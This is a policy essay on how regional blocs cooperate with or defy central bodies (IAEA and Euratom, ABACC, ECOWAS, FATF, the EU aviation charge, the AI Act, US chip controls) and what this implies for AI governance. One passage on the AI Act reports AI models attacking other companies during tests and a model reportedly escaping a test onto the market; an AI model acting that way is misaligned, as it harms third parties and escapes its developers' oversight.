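The IAEA's inspectors may go beyond observing if they find an unforeseen need that is "essential and urgent". Euratom can object to a particular inspector, but if repeated objections impede inspections, the IAEA's board considers the matter. The agreement also limits how much routine inspection the agency does at each plant. This limit is based on the assumption that Euratom keeps up its own reports and inspections. If Euratom stops doing so, the IAEA can ask a joint committee to reconsider the limit.

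Fischer described the IAEA's work as a "thin" layer of sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. A thin layer can be enough to expose widespread cheating. If Euratom reports 1,000 measurements and 50 have been falsified, the IAEA has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them by checking 60 measurements at random. If only 10 have been falsified, the chance falls to about 46 per cent, so cheating on a small scale will often be missed. The method also fails if the cheat can predict which samples the IAEA will choose.

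The IAEA had good reasons to accept this. Its director general, Sigvard Eklund, said that the agreement would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons under the treaty's safeguards. Refusing might have kept West Germany and Italy out of the treaty altogether. Euratom had more than a decade of experience, so relying on its work saved the agency a great deal of effort. The IAEA could still take its own measurements, so it did not have to rely on Euratom's findings alone.

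But the agreement caused problems for the agency. It took effect only in 1977 and was hard to put into practice. The European Commission (1979) wrote that delicate compromises, including the use of "joint teams" of inspectors, had taken long and difficult discussions. Japan insisted on terms comparable to Euratom's before it ratified the treaty, much as Cole had feared.

### Standing between: Argentina and Brazil

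In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had an enrichment programme that the IAEA could not fully inspect, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. They began by opening their enrichment plants to each other. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, Brazilians visited Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in 1987 and Argentines visited Aramar in Brazil in 1988.

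In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two countries, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed an agreement that made the IAEA responsible for safeguards too. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, years after they had accepted inspection.

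Argentine and Brazilian experts inspect each other's nuclear plants. In August 2025, ABACC trained twelve Brazilian inspectors on the surveillance systems in Argentine facilities (ABACC, 2025). Inspectors from each country have strong reason to be thorough, and they know the other country's inspectors will be just as thorough. The IAEA checks both countries and must reach its own conclusions, though it shares equipment with ABACC and often inspects alongside it.

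Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), in *30 years of ABACC*, count more than 3,200 inspections over three decades, including 114 in 2020 despite the pandemic. All of them work for the agency, so they naturally present it as a success. They write that when inspectors cannot explain a discrepancy, ABACC's staff report it to a commission, which informs the government concerned. A government that has broken its commitments must correct the breach.

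The commission has two members from each country, so neither side can outvote the other, and a serious accusation could end in deadlock. If that happens, the IAEA can still refer a violation to the Security Council without the commission's agreement. The two governments can therefore settle small problems privately, and other countries don't have to rely on them to report a serious violation.

ABACC may also have helped its members avoid stricter checks. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's Additional Protocol gives the agency's inspectors extra legal rights, while ABACC runs an accounting system. Yet in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, accepted the four-way agreement as an alternative to the protocol for countries that wanted to buy sensitive technology. Argentina and Brazil could therefore qualify without giving the IAEA those rights.

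Still, the arrangement has lasted. In December 2025, ABACC and the IAEA each sent six inspectors to a joint course on Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025).

### Acting first: Cuba, Liberia and Kosovo

Regional blocs have been most willing to act alone when they thought the Security Council would be too slow or too divided. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy wanted to stop ships from bringing more, but states normally treat a blockade as an act of war, and the Soviet Union could veto any request for the Council's permission. He turned to the Organization of American States, which had sanctioned the Dominican Republic two years earlier. On 23 October its members recommended, with no votes against, that governments take all necessary measures, including armed force, to keep Soviet military supplies from reaching Cuba. The blockade,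 which Kennedy called a "quarantine", began the next day.

The Security Council debated the Cuban missile crisis but adopted no resolution. American government lawyers argued that the OAS had only recommended the quarantine, so it was not "enforcement action" under Article 53. They also suggested that the Council had in effect authorised the quarantine by not condemning it. But that reasoning would let every permanent member authorise its own bloc's actions by vetoing any condemnation, as the United States could have done. The OAS vote gave Kennedy valuable political cover, but the crisis was settled by a bargain in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey.

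The UN Security Council was more inattentive than divided over Liberia. Civil war broke out in December 1989, and by the following summer rebels held most of the country. In August 1990 a committee of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent several thousand troops, most of them Nigerian. President Samuel Doe had asked for help, so ECOWAS could argue that Liberia had consented, but he controlled little beyond part of the capital. Some French-speaking members, notably Burkina Faso, objected that the committee had no authority to send troops.

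The UN Security Council first commended ECOWAS in a statement by its president in January 1991. It did so again in November 1992 in Resolution 788, which imposed an arms embargo on Liberia but exempted the ECOWAS force. It never said that ECOWAS had needed its permission. The Council's approval after the fact made the operation more acceptable but did little to help it succeed. The war went on until 1996, and Charles Taylor, the rebel leader whom the force had kept out of the capital, won the 1997 election.

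NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 tested the limits of this approach. NATO is a military alliance rather than a regional organisation of the kind the UN Charter describes, and Yugoslavia had never been a member, so nobody could claim it had consented. In 1998 the Security Council had found that violence in the province of Kosovo threatened peace in the region, but Russia and China would not authorise force. NATO attacked in March 1999 without asking for a vote. Two days later, twelve of the Council's fifteen members rejected a Russian draft condemning the bombing. After 78 days Yugoslavia withdrew its forces, and in June the Council authorised an international peacekeeping force in Kosovo.

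An independent commission, set up by Sweden's prime minister and led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham, judged NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Russia, China and India, however, condemned the bombing. Russia later cited Kosovo when it defended its annexation of Crimea, an example of how a bloc that acts without approval makes it easier for others to do so for worse reasons.

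In 2000, African governments tried to give regional intervention a legal basis in advance when they adopted the African Union's founding act. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, and does not mention the UN Security Council. Members have arguably consented beforehand, but lawyers disagree about whether a treaty among them can replace the Council authorisation that Article 53 of the UN Charter requires. In 2005 the African Union accepted that the Council should approve an intervention, but said that in urgent cases approval could come afterwards.

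The African Union has never used its power under Article 4(h) to intervene in a member state without the government's consent. It came closest in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused to admit the force. Burundi's president said his people would fight the troops. In January 2016 the Union's leaders, who alone could order an intervention, decided not to send the force without his consent.

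### Acting first without breaking a rule: mpox

Blocs can also act before a central authority does, in ways that need no permission. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency the next day. The WHO had already called its emergency committee to meet, so the one-day lead is weak evidence that the region was faster.

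Neither declaration was binding, so a country that disagreed with either could ignore it. Both were meant to attract attention, money and vaccines. Because the two decisions did not conflict, the agencies could share the work, and in September they launched a joint response plan. The WHO ended its emergency a year later, while Africa CDC kept its own in place longer because it judged the danger within Africa differently. Regional and central bodies can disagree without much difficulty when they only issue warnings.

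### Refusing: the African boycott of UN sanctions on Libya

In 1992 and 1993 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya, including a ban on flights, because Gaddafi would not hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The United States and Britain wanted to try them in their own courts. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country, and the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the African Union's predecessor, backed that offer for years without result.

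At their summit in Burkina Faso in June 1998, the OAU's leaders decided to stop applying the UN Security Council's sanctions on Libya from September unless Washington and London agreed to a trial in a neutral country. They exempted religious, humanitarian and OAU flights immediately. The decision was hard to defend legally because the sanctions were binding. The leaders pointed to a February ruling in which the International Court of Justice agreed to hear Libya's case, but the court had not suspended the sanctions.

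In August the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges, and the Council endorsed the plan three days later. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The African decision was probably one reason the two governments changed their minds. The sanctions were losing their value because a whole continent had announced it would ignore them, and the Council had no practical way to punish some fifty governments at once. But the court's ruling and pressure from some of the victims' families had also weakened the American and British position.

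The OAU asked for something specific that its opponents could grant without losing face. It did not reject the Council's authority in general, and it gave the two governments about three months to reconsider. A bloc that simply announced it would ignore the Council might have achieved much less.

### Setting conditions: the Kadi judgment

The EU's refusal came from judges. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his money. The EU did so through its own regulation, and nobody showed Kadi the evidence or gave him a hearing.

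Kadi sued, and in September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, because it violated his rights to defend himself, to have a court review his case and to own property. The judges reviewed only the EU's law and claimed no power over the Security Council, but they held that no treaty obligation, even one under the UN Charter, could exempt EU law from the EU's own basic rights. This left EU governments with two duties that might conflict, since the Security Council still required them to freeze his money.

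The court kept the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2013. By then the UN had removed him from its own list.

The Kadi judgment affected the UN Security Council as well as the EU. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine people's requests to be removed from its sanctions list. Other governments and courts had also pressed for reform, but Kadi made the problem hard to ignore, because a list that European courts might refuse to apply was less useful to everyone.

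### What separates the responses

The table compares the cases by what the bloc could use without outside help, how far the central body had taken the bloc's views into account, and who paid for the measure.

| Case | The bloc's own means | Its say in the central decision | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League, Libya (2011) | Little beyond its political standing | It made the request | NATO members and Libyans |
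| African Union, Libya (2011) | Mediators | The Council noted its plan but authorised force | Libyans and African migrants |
| Euratom (1973) | Inspectors, penalties and a court | It negotiated the terms | Euratom, for most inspections |
| ABACC (1991) | Inspectors from both countries | It was a party to the agreement | Argentina and Brazil |
| OAS, Cuba (1962) | Mainly the American navy | The Council made no decision | The United States |
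| ECOWAS, Liberia (1990) | Mainly Nigerian troops | The Council had not yet acted | Nigeria and Liberians |
| NATO, Kosovo (1999) | Air forces | Three members held vetoes, but so did Russia and China | NATO members and Yugoslav civilians |
| Africa CDC, mpox (2024) | Its own power to declare an emergency | It decided separately | African health services and donors |
| OAU, Libya (1998) | Members' control of their airports | The Council had not adopted its proposal | Libya and its African neighbours |
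| EU, Kadi (2008) | A court that could annul EU law | Britain and France sat on the Council | Kadi |

How a bloc responds to central authority seems to depend most on whether it has its own institutions. Euratom could insist on being the intermediary between the IAEA and Euratom's members because it already had trained inspectors. The Arab League had no air force of its own to send to Libya, so it had to ask others to act. But the African Union has had a legal power to intervene since 2001 and did not use it in Burundi, which suggests that formal authority matters little unless members are willing to accept the burden of using it.

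Whether a bloc was consulted helps explain the African refusal of 1998, since the OAU had argued for a neutral trial for years before it lost patience, but it explains the Kadi case poorly. Britain and France had permanent seats on the Security Council and could have blocked the sanctions, yet an EU court still struck down the law that applied them. The judges asked whether Kadi had received a hearing, which did not depend on how European governments had voted.

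A bloc's response can depend on what its members stand to gain or lose. African governments had little to gain from a flight ban that cut them off from a neighbour, and they refused to keep applying it. Nigeria paid heavily for the Liberian operation, but it was the largest power in the region and had its own reasons to stop Taylor. A central body that wants compliance would benefit from finding out who will bear the burden of a measure before adopting it.

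These explanations fit the cases partly because they were devised afterward. In 2011, the African Union's plan for Libya was set aside, its negotiators were prevented from flying in, and the war hurt many Africans. Based on the pattern above, it might have defied the Security Council, as its predecessor had, but it kept promising to act consistently with Resolution 1973. Three of its members had voted for the resolution, and it had no means of stopping NATO's aircraft.

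### Which lessons carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. Sophia Hatz concludes that this common comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, though critics often say they are too different to compare. The comparison provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows which methods would probably fail. She also relays a warning, which applies to every case above, that history does not show what would have happened otherwise and that a single episode is a small sample.

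The division of labour between Euratom and the IAEA looks transferable to anything that inspectors can count. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance with AI treaties might be no harder than nuclear verification if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early. Regional inspectors could keep a register of chips in their members' data centres, and an international agency could check a random selection. The EU, whose AI Office already supervises general-purpose models, might well insist on such an arrangement before letting foreign inspectors in.

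The method works less well for software. An inspector who finds all the plutonium present can be fairly confident that nobody has built a bomb with it, but finding all the chips present doesn't show what people have trained on them. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Random checks are a poor defence if one violation is enough to cause harm, since sparse sampling often misses small numbers of violations.

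ABACC may be the better model for the United States and China. It began with two rivals, Argentina and Brazil, that each had something to hide, and neither had to trust a distant agency more than its own experts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present together. But Argentina and Brazil were already improving their relations when they opened their nuclear plants to each other, and neither had nuclear weapons. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side may reveal sensitive information. A visit to a frontier AI laboratory would carry the same risk.

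The Kadi judgment is relevant to AI because private companies own most frontier systems. If the Security Council ordered states to cut off a named developer, the company could ask the EU's courts to annul the European law that carried out the order. The judges would ask what evidence there was and whether the company had been able to answer it. Much of that evidence might come from American or Chinese intelligence, which those governments would be reluctant to disclose. For its AI orders to survive legal challenges in Europe, a central body would therefore need to set up a way to give reasons and hear appeals before issuing the first one.

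## Whether rules can be enforced without a central mandate

The Security Council ordered every state to freeze Yassin Kadi's money, but banks froze it under European and national law. A group of states, a regional bloc or a single government can similarly close markets, cut off supplies and make banks or customs officers check for rule-breakers without an order from the Council. Governments have done this for decades with mixed results, which depend heavily on how the target's government can retaliate.

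### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets global standards against money laundering. G7 leaders founded it at their Paris summit in July 1989 because drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history, lists sixteen founding members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries the leaders invited.

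The founders signed no treaty. According to FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the document is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", and members take decisions by consensus. FATF nonetheless puts pressure on governments, in four steps:

1. It publishes standards. The first forty recommendations, from 1990, set out the laws and powers a country needs to detect and punish money laundering.
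2. Officials from other countries review whether a government has the right laws and whether it uses them, measured against eleven goals. FATF publishes the result.
3. A country that does badly enough, for instance by scoring low on six of the eleven goals, goes before a review group. FATF agrees a plan and a timetable with the government, and keeps the country on a public "grey list" until it has carried out the plan.
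4. The worst cases go on a "black list". FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) explains that FATF then "calls on all members and urges all jurisdictions" to examine dealings with these countries more closely. In the most serious cases it calls for countermeasures, such as closing branches of the country's banks.

FATF cannot fine anyone, so the penalty comes mostly from private banks. A bank that deals with a listed country must make more checks, and its regulator may punish it if it misses something. Many banks therefore charge more or stop dealing with the country. Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

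The Pacific island of Nauru had licensed about 400 banks that existed only on paper. FATF listed Nauru in 2000 and called for countermeasures the next year. Agence Europe's *FATF welcomes UN resolution* (2005) reported that Nauru had abolished the banks and that FATF removed it from the list in October 2005. FATF named 23 countries and territories in its first campaign, including Nauru, and had cleared them all by 2007. Russia and Israel were on the first list and later became members. By February 2019, FATF had publicly named 69 countries and removed 44 of them after they made reforms.

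FATF itself decides when a reform is good enough, so these numbers may overstate its success. Its reviews also show that passing a law is easier than applying it. None of the countries it had assessed by 2019 was highly effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, and 44 per cent were rated low.

Listing also has little effect on a government that already operates without foreign banks. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that in October 2026 FATF again called for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. Iran had not carried out most of a 2016 plan. At the same meeting, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, and warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly. All five countries have much more to lose from a listing than North Korea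 does.

FATF is also lenient with its most powerful members. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for knowing who really owns American companies, but FATF did not list the country. Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not listed it, probably because decisions need consensus and several members are on good terms with Moscow.

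#### Regional bodies and the Security Council

FATF has only 40 members, according to the Austrian finance ministry's page *Financial Action Task Force*. It reaches about 200 countries through nine regional bodies, such as GIABA in West Africa. By 2004, all the regional bodies that then existed had agreed to review their members using FATF's method. As with Euratom, regional inspectors do much of the work, and the centre checks its quality.

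The regional bodies are associate members, so they may attend meetings and comment on drafts, but only full members adopt the standards. Two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council, are full members, and none from Africa is. A West African government can therefore be listed for failing to meet rules it had little part in making. The complaint that safety coalitions act like cartels would apply here too, yet most governments have tolerated the arrangement because they need foreign banks.

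The UN Security Council endorsed FATF's standards in Resolution 1617, sixteen years after the G7 founded FATF, but did not order states to follow them. In the resolution's text, reproduced in United Nations' *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005), the Council "decides" in the first paragraph that all states shall freeze the assets of people linked to al-Qaeda, but in the seventh only "strongly urges" them to implement FATF's standards. In 2019 the Council went further in Resolution 2462, which, according to FATF's president at the time, made it binding law that states must criminalise every kind of terrorist financing. FATF had already been pressing governments to do this for years, so the central mandate came after FATF had written the rule and put it into practice.

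An AI version of FATF would need companies to act on its list of countries, as banks do with FATF's. Cloud providers could refuse to rent computing power to developers in a listed country, and insurers could refuse to cover firms that used those developers' models. This might work well against a small state that offered careless developers a haven, since it would want customers abroad. It would work badly against the United States, because the largest cloud providers and chip designers are American and would have little reason to act on a list that Washington opposed. FATF, by contrast, had the support of the G7 countries' banks from the beginning.

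### The carbon charge on foreign airlines

In 2012 the European Union tried to enforce an emissions rule on the world's airlines by itself. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had left emissions from international flights to the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. A decade later ICAO still had not set a binding limit, so the EU extended its own carbon market to aviation.

Any airline flying to or from an EU airport had to hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted on the flight, including the part outside Europe. Airlines received most of their allowances free and had to buy the rest. The fine was €100 for each missing allowance, and the EU could ban an airline that persistently refused to comply. On a flight from San Francisco to London, less than a tenth of the emissions occur in European airspace, so American airlines said the EU was regulating the skies over Canada and the Atlantic.

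The American airlines' trade association and three of its members sued in London, and the English court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the law in December 2011. The court reasoned that the law applied to an aircraft only because it was at a European airport, where the EU may set conditions even though some of the pollution occurred elsewhere. It also held that the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, did not bind the EU, which had never joined it.

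The ruling settled the matter under EU law, but foreign governments had no duty to accept a European court's view of their rights. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and more than twenty governments met in Moscow to list ways of retaliating. Airbus said that China was holding back orders for aircraft worth about $12 billion. In November President Obama signed a law that let his transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. If the secretary had used that power, American airlines could not have obeyed both American and European law.

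By then the EU had begun to retreat. On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed to stop enforcing the charge on flights into and out of Europe, saying that ICAO needed room to reach an agreement. In 2016 ICAO adopted a scheme called CORSIA, which makes airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset growth in their own emissions above a baseline. Countries may stay out until 2027. The EU kept charging for flights within Europe, including those of foreign airlines, and in 2023 extended the exemption for most other flights to the end of 2026.

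ICAO had done little for years, and it probably agreed to CORSIA partly because the alternative was a European scheme. CORSIA is weaker than the EU's rule but covers far more of the world. The EU gave up most of what it had won in court, so the outcome could also be called a failure. A bloc that enforces an AI rule alone might get a similar bargain, in which it backs down and a central body adopts a milder version.

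The retaliation worked partly because it hit Airbus's aircraft sales. The EU's climate officials had no stake in those sales, but the governments of France, Germany, Spain and Britain listened to Airbus. A government that wanted to stop the EU from enforcing an AI rule would look for a company with similar influence.

### The European Union's AI Act

Like the airline charge, the AI Act reaches foreign companies through what they sell in the EU. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Foreign developers usually have to appoint a representative in the EU as well. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These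 extra duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission first asks the developer for information. If the answers are not good enough, it can evaluate the model itself and then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

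The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Commission, which has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These resources may be enough to examine a few models thoroughly, but developers have far more specialists and know their systems much better.

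#### The first requests for information

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked developers of leading models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

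Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. Developers have reason to answer because the Act lets the Commission fine them for ignoring a request or giving misleading information. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and noted that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

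In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to answer questions. Both had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. Virkkunen said that the industry's warnings about the danger of its own systems might be marketing, but that companies should not put a system on the market if they believe it is dangerous.

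Whether the Act covers such attacks is disputed, because it exempts testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the EU would not apply its rules during tests, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face.

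This is a sensible aim, because an escaped model can do harm whether or not its developer has ever sold it. But the argument is legally weak, because these rules normally apply to a model when its developer places it on the market, and the developer of an escaped model did not do that. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if it asked how a developer tests and contains the models it already sells in Europe. If it fines OpenAI or Anthropic over an unreleased model, it should expect to defend the fine in court.

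By early December the Commission appeared to have asked many questions but fined no frontier developer under the Act. However, on 2 December a ban took effect on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million. The same day the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Few governments would retaliate over that ban, so a fine on OpenAI for weak safety testing would be a harder test of the EU's resolve.

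#### American pressure

In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. That August he threatened such countries with tariffs and limits on their purchases of American chips. In December his trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. These complaints were mostly about the EU's rules on platforms and competition, but the United States could use the same threats to protect an American AI developer. Singling out companies such as Mistral and SAP follows the method that worked in 2012, when the pressure fell on Airbus.

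In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It said technical standards were late and companies needed relief, while critics suspected American pressure. The proposal did not change when the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models under the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI.

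Fewer governments have a reason to object to the EU's rules than in 2012, because most countries have an airline but no frontier developer. But an airline that wants to fly to Paris has to land there, while a developer can keep a new model out of Europe. Meta did that in 2024 with some of its models, blaming unpredictable regulation. European companies then have to do without the model, and they may pressure the Commission themselves.

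### American controls on chips

The United States enforces its own rules on AI hardware almost everywhere without asking the UN or the countries concerned. Its export controls cover chips sold from America and many chips made abroad with American technology. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of a similar rule.

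Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to prevent this, which took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their top speed,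 those chips would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and more than a year to reach 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore still do useful work abroad without a licence but would struggle to train a leading model.

The rule regulates data centres through their suppliers. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not share that information, the government presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports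 that an owner who starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission, and that one who already does so has 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". The law firm adds that some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

The rule also affects countries friendly to the United States. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the United States already required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and that the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on. Chips for American companies in those countries are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes another licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates and says that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption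 unless they have special approval. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day the rule came out, so joining the American coalition did not protect them from it.

The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Some governments are already adjusting. Malaysia's trade minister had no say in the American rule, but Malaysian data centres need American chips, and in November he said they would have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use.

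US export controls on chips provide stronger enforcement than the EU's AI Act, because a developer needs chips before it can train a model, whereas the EU can close its market only after a company has built something to sell. But the controls are meant to keep computing power from rivals, and a licence does not depend on whether the customer tests its models. Nor do the controls affect careless developers in the United States. The United States could make safety a condition of chip licences, and many countries would probably comply, though they could fairly ask why American developers did not have to meet the same condition.

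Smugglers also get chips into China, and Chinese companies are designing their own. Beijing can retaliate too. In October 2025, after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Washington can easily enforce its rules on Malaysia or Brazil, but it has to account for retaliation when it tightens them on China.

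### When a developer would rather pay

Suppose a developer earns €60 billion a year, €12 billion of it from one regional bloc. The bloc adopts a safety rule that would cost the developer €3 billion to follow, perhaps by delaying its next model. The bloc can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €1.8 billion. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine, it would save €1.2 billion by breaking the rule.

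The bloc can also close its market. If the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of losing a year's sales there, worth €12 billion, its expected loss is €3.6 billion. That is more than the €3 billion cost of obeying, so it obeys. Any chance above 25 per cent would be enough.

The developer's home government can change this calculation. It might threaten the bloc with tariffs, making the developer doubt that the bloc will close its market. If the chance of closure falls to 10 per cent, the expected loss is only €1.2 billion. The home government might also punish companies that obey the foreign rule, as the American law on airlines would have allowed.

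| Situation | Chance of losing the market | Expected loss from disobeying | Cost of obeying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, certain, and no closure | 0% | €1.8 billion | €3 billion | Disobey |
| Credible threat to close the market | 30% | €3.6 billion | €3 billion | Obey |
| Home state threatens tariffs and the bloc wavers | 10% | €1.2 billion | €3 billion | Disobey |
| Home state fines the developer €1 billion for obeying | 30% | €3.6 billion | €4 billion | Disobey |
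| A coalition with 40% of the developer's sales | 15% | €3.6 billion | €3 billion | Obey |

Only the first row includes the fine, which would add at most €1.8 billion to the loss. The figures also count lost sales as lost profit. If the developer saved costs equal to 40 per cent of those sales by not serving the bloc's customers, it would lose only €7.2 billion in a year, and the chance of closure would have to be about 42 per cent. But a market might stay closed for several years while competitors took the customers.

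Most duties under the AI Act cost far less than €3 billion to meet. A developer can summarise its training data or report an incident for a tiny fraction of the maximum fine, so fines should be enough to make developers comply with such duties. But the fines are too small to make a developer hold back a valuable model. The Commission could do that only if it were ready to close the market, and if both the developer and its government believed it would.

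In the last row, the market is larger, so a much smaller chance of closure is enough. This is the best argument for joining forces with other countries. A binding UN Security Council resolution would help by making American retaliation less likely, but the United States could veto it.

### The main instruments compared

The table sets out seven ways to make or enforce an AI rule. The inspection agency is modeled on the IAEA, the regional treaty is the Council of Europe's convention, and the market coalition is the one LaForge and Orr propose. The bilateral channel is between Washington and Beijing, and the voluntary accord is the White House Accord. Of these, only EU law and the Council's powers already combine binding rules with real penalties, and leaving either is slow or practically impossible for a state. A company can leave EU law more easily, by no longer selling in Europe.

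| Instrument | Who consents | Who is bound | Who verifies | Penalty | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding Council resolution | All UN members, in advance, by joining; each decision needs nine votes and no veto | All UN members, and companies through national law | Member states and experts whom the Council appoints | Sanctions or force | The Council has to end the measure; the Charter has no withdrawal clause |
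| Inspection agency | Each state that joins and accepts inspection | Those states | The agency's inspectors | Loss of help and privileges; a report to the Council | By giving notice, three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Regional treaty | Each state that ratifies | Those states, once the treaty is in force | The parties, by reporting to one another | None beyond criticism | By giving about three months' notice |
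| EU law | Member states, through the EU treaties, even when outvoted | Member states and companies that sell in the EU | The AI Office and national authorities | Fines and loss of the market | A state leaves the EU, normally within two years of giving notice; a company stops selling there |
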